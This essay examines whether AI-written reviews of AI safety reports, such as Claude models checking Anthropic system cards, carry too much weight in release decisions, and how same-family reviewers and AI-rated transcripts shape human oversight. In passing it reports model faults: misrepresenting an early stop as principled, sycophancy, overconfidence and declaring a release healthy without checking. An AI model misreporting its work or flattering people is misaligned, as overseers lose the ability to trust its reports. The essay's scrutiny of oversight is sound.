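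In a hurried meeting, people could easily confuse whether a safety report is accurate with whether the model is safe. A director might hear "Claude checked the safety report and found nothing false" and repeat it to somebody who missed the meeting as "Claude thinks the model is safe". The head of product could cause the same confusion without intending to mislead anyone, by asking an AI whether her memo accurately described the completed tests. The AI would say yes, but its answer would not cover the tests still to run.

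A review of this kind also doesn't question the company's choice of comparison. In a comment on thezvi's post, one reader objected that Anthropic was releasing new models after finding them less capable than Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. Each release could look cautious by that standard while the publicly available models kept getting stronger. The Opus 4.8 card concludes overall that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and its introduction calls Opus 4.8 the company's most capable general-access model. Both statements can be true, so a reviewer looking for false statements would find nothing wrong.

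Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, has made the best case for publishing a Claude review of a safety report. Outsiders can't read the company's Slack, so they can't check whether the report matches what the company's researchers think. If Anthropic assures them that it does, they have to trust its judgement on a messy question where it has a strong incentive to prefer one answer. If it publishes a Claude review, they only have to believe that it didn't lie about what it asked and what the model replied. In remarks that thezvi quotes, Thomas argues that this is much easier to believe than the company's own view of what "a neutral party would have said".

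That argument depends on the model being a good judge, and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to test this. Anthropic could alter the summary to make it unreasonable to various degrees and see whether the verdict changed. Suppose it prepared 20 drafts, each leaving out one serious concern that researchers had discussed on Slack. Mythos Preview's finding that the real draft had no such omission would be reassuring if it had flagged 19 of these drafts, but would mean very little if it had flagged only four and approved the other 16.

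Thezvi agreed with Shlegeris and suggested going further by letting selected outsiders question Mythos Preview at length while it has access to internal material, with someone watching for leaked secrets. The outsiders would then choose the questions instead of the company. The company also couldn't edit awkward answers, which may be a reason for it to refuse.

### Reviewers from the same family

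According to the LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, the systems that evaluated Opus 4.8 come largely from its own family of models. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions. The post argues that some of the card's verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but it praises the card's thoroughness and doesn't conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

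Claude models work at several stages of Anthropic's testing. Opus 4.7 helped review Opus 4.8's behaviour in training, and Mythos Preview then reviewed the resulting section of the card. For Mythos 5, an automated grader based on Sonnet 4.6 scored some of the tests of whether the model would help with malicious coding. This grader had replaced one based on Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic warned that the change might make the results look slightly different from those in earlier cards.

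A model could judge related models fairly and still miss the same problems they do. This worry is separate from favouritism, which the self-preference scores measure. Anthropic trains its models to follow the same constitution, a document setting out the values it wants Claude to have. If that document led every Claude model to regard some harmful habit as polite, a Claude reviewer would have no reason to flag it.

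The criticism that Anthropic has published is good evidence that its AI reviewer doesn't bury human doubts, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer can find faults that people have missed. The review of the Opus 4.7 assessment disclosed that its writers were short of time, which a reviewer that always defended its model family would hardly have done. The Opus 4.8 review is an even better example, because it drew attention to a closely related model's habit of passing off an early stop as a principled decision. In both cases, though, the reviewer was passing on doubts that people already had. It attributed the open questions about Opus 4.7 to the assessment's own writers, and it described the habit as prominent in internal discussions.

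A developer could also have two models investigate separately and see whether they agree, but two Claude models would probably share any blind spot that came from their training.

Outside testers answer the objection more directly because they have their own ideas about what to look for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the company Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8. The research organization METR tested Mythos 5, and its results were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model remained well below human engineers at AI research and development. However, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 itself, and METR's results on research ability aren't evidence that the section on alignment is right. Testing a model also can't show whether a company's report matches its private discussions. Outside testers and the Claude review check different things, so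 neither can replace the other.

### AI ratings inside the evidence

The evidence for a release decision may include AI judgements before anyone asks an AI for its opinion. To study Opus 4.8's behaviour in training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts. Tools running on Opus 4.7 summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

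People could not have read all of these transcripts themselves. The whole alignment assessment took over a hundred hours of expert time, and a hundred hours spent only on 300,000 of the transcripts would have allowed 1.2 seconds for each. The experts needed the ratings to decide where to look. This makes omission errors possible, because they might never read a transcript that contains a serious problem but has a bland summary.

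These ratings are less open to manipulation in a dispute than a commissioned analysis, because the developer produces them routinely, usually before anyone knows which side a result will help. They are also less likely to raise suspicion. The safety team would ask who had commissioned the head of product's two pages, but it might not ask the same about a reported rate of one problem in a thousand training episodes, even though a model's summaries helped to produce that figure.

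In the process Anthropic describes, a person, not an AI, makes the final judgement. Specialists document their findings on a model's capabilities, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the model affects the company's latest risk report. But *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* notes that Anthropic's current safety policy relies on an overall assessment of risk instead of fixed thresholds, so more depends on researchers' judgement. A well-written AI summary is more likely to sway an overall assessment than to change whether a score clears a fixed threshold.

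### Disputes over release pace

Real AI developers have had arguments like the one at the invented company. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems much more capable than today's, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two months later, The Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush their tests of the model GPT-4o to meet its May launch date, and had about a week to finish them. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

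The people on each side of those disputes relied on their own account of what had happened. There is no record of anyone citing an AI's opinion to show that the testing had been long enough. Chatbots were much weaker then, and fewer people would have thought to ask one.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but decided not to make it generally available. Nine days later it released Opus 4.7, together with a review stating that the people who wrote the alignment assessment would have liked more time. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* criticizes the system card for not making clear why the company held back one model and released the other.

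In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview succeeded fully in 72% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 1.2%, according to thezvi. This gap suggests that Opus 4.7 can do less damage, so a company can reasonably accept more uncertainty about its behaviour.

Wanting more time to explain a result is also different from opposing a release. The accounts of the Opus 4.7 review don't describe a split between staff and executives, or anyone citing the review against a colleague. If there had been a split, an executive who wanted to launch could have quoted the review's finding that the summary was fair, and a researcher who wanted to wait could have quoted its mention of the time pressure.

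### The argument for outsized weight

Without a known case, the claim that AI verdicts get more weight than they deserve in release disputes is an inference from five premises of unequal strength:

1. Staff and executives have visible stakes in the release date (shown).
2. The AI appears to have none (plausible).
3. Colleagues give its verdict more weight for that reason (untested).
4. Executives read safety evidence as laypeople (plausible).
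5. Leadership controls what the AI can see and who receives its answer (plausible).

People who work at AI developers often own shares in them, so a safety engineer who argues for delay may be arguing against her own financial interest. This should make her more persuasive, because people are more credible when they argue against their own interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company even though he expected to lose his vested shares. A director who assumes that only the AI is disinterested, because both sides have a stake in the decision, would overlook this kind of evidence.

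Most companies that consult a chatbot use another company's product, but an AI developer would probably use its own, and some of the people in the meeting may have helped build it. The analysis might even come from a model closely related to the one awaiting release. These ties could weaken the impression that the AI has nothing to gain, although investors in the fund experiment followed a chatbot just as readily after learning that its owner would profit. Those investors had no inside knowledge of how the chatbot worked, so engineers and executives at a developer could well react differently.

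Thomas's remarks are slight evidence for the third premise. He works at an AI developer, and he contrasted a judgement made under pressure to reach a particular answer with one made by a model. This comes very close to saying that a model's verdict deserves more trust because the model isn't under that pressure. But he was discussing how a company could convince outsiders, and he specified a judge whose character people broadly understand, so he was relying on more than the model's lack of a stake in the answer. Nobody has tested whether a leadership group would reason the same way about a colleague's analysis.

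The fourth premise matters because, in the experiments on advice, professionals gave an algorithm's advice little weight while the public gave it more. Some executives at AI developers are former researchers and would be closer to the professionals. But a shortage of time could make even an expert read as a layperson would. The card for Opus 4.7 has 232 pages and the one for Mythos Preview has 244. A director with an hour to spare will read the summary, which the reviewer of the Opus 4.7 assessment found milder than the details. If she also receives a two-page AI analysis, she may find it easier to read than the summary.

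It is harder to say which side controls the analysis. In Anthropic's reviews, the people who wrote the safety assessment seem to have commissioned the analysis themselves, giving the model access to internal discussions and asking it to look for faults in their work. This is almost the reverse of what the head of product did. People other than executives can therefore write the prompt, although a company's leaders can still decide which systems an AI may search and what it may publish.

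Access to Slack would have corrected one of the worst faults in the invented analysis, because the AI could have found the safety team's arguments about the unfinished tests. But it would also have introduced other distortions. Executives may discuss a launch in conversation or in private channels that the AI can't read, while engineers leave a long written record. The AI would then have detailed evidence of the engineers' doubts but little about the commercial reasons for haste, so even a large and honest record could be lopsided.

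### Forces that work against it

Staff at an AI developer know a great deal about the faults of its models, partly because they document them. People who tried early versions of Opus 4.8 reported overconfidence and mild sycophancy. Anthropic found surprisingly many cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Anthropic's list of shortcomings for Mythos 5 includes reporting that a production release was healthy without checking sufficiently, which is especially relevant to the head of product's analysis. The release was presumably an update to working software, not the launch of an AI model, but a safety engineer could fairly raise the example with the leadership group.

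Knowing about such faults doesn't reliably stop people from trusting a model too much. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that in the first weeks after Anthropic's employees began to use Mythos Preview, several of them claimed it had made major research contributions, and the claims didn't hold up under closer inspection. These employees overrated the model at first despite knowing AI unusually well, but they had colleagues who looked into the claims. A leadership group that has to decide on a release by Friday may not have time to check a two-page analysis as closely.

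AI verdicts may also favour delay. A model asked to look for gaps in a safety report will usually find some, as both of Mythos Preview's reviews show, and a safety team can use those gaps to ask for more tests. If leadership groups gave too much weight to such verdicts, they would release models too slowly. People in the experiment sided with an AI against a human only when the AI was more permissive, but that is weak evidence that executives would ignore an AI that recommended waiting.

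The Opus 4.7 release is weaker evidence than it might seem. Anthropic published a critical review by Mythos Preview on the day it released the model, but the review contained no recommendation to delay, only a caution to keep the limitations in mind. Mythos Preview reviewed a near-final draft, so its comments probably arrived when the release decision was also close to final. A review meant to influence the release date would have to come earlier, while the testers could still act on it.

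The safety team, which understands the tests better than the head of product does, can also commission its own analysis. If the directors see that each side has an AI analysis that supports it, they may disregard both analyses.

That would remove the extra weight, but it wouldn't necessarily leave the two sides equal. When neither analysis persuades anyone, the outcome depends on who has the authority to decide and what happens by default. If the model is released on the planned date unless the leadership group votes to stop it, the launch goes ahead. If the safety team has to sign off first, the model stays in testing. The head of product would then need a more persuasive analysis than the safety team's, and the safety team would have less reason to commission one.
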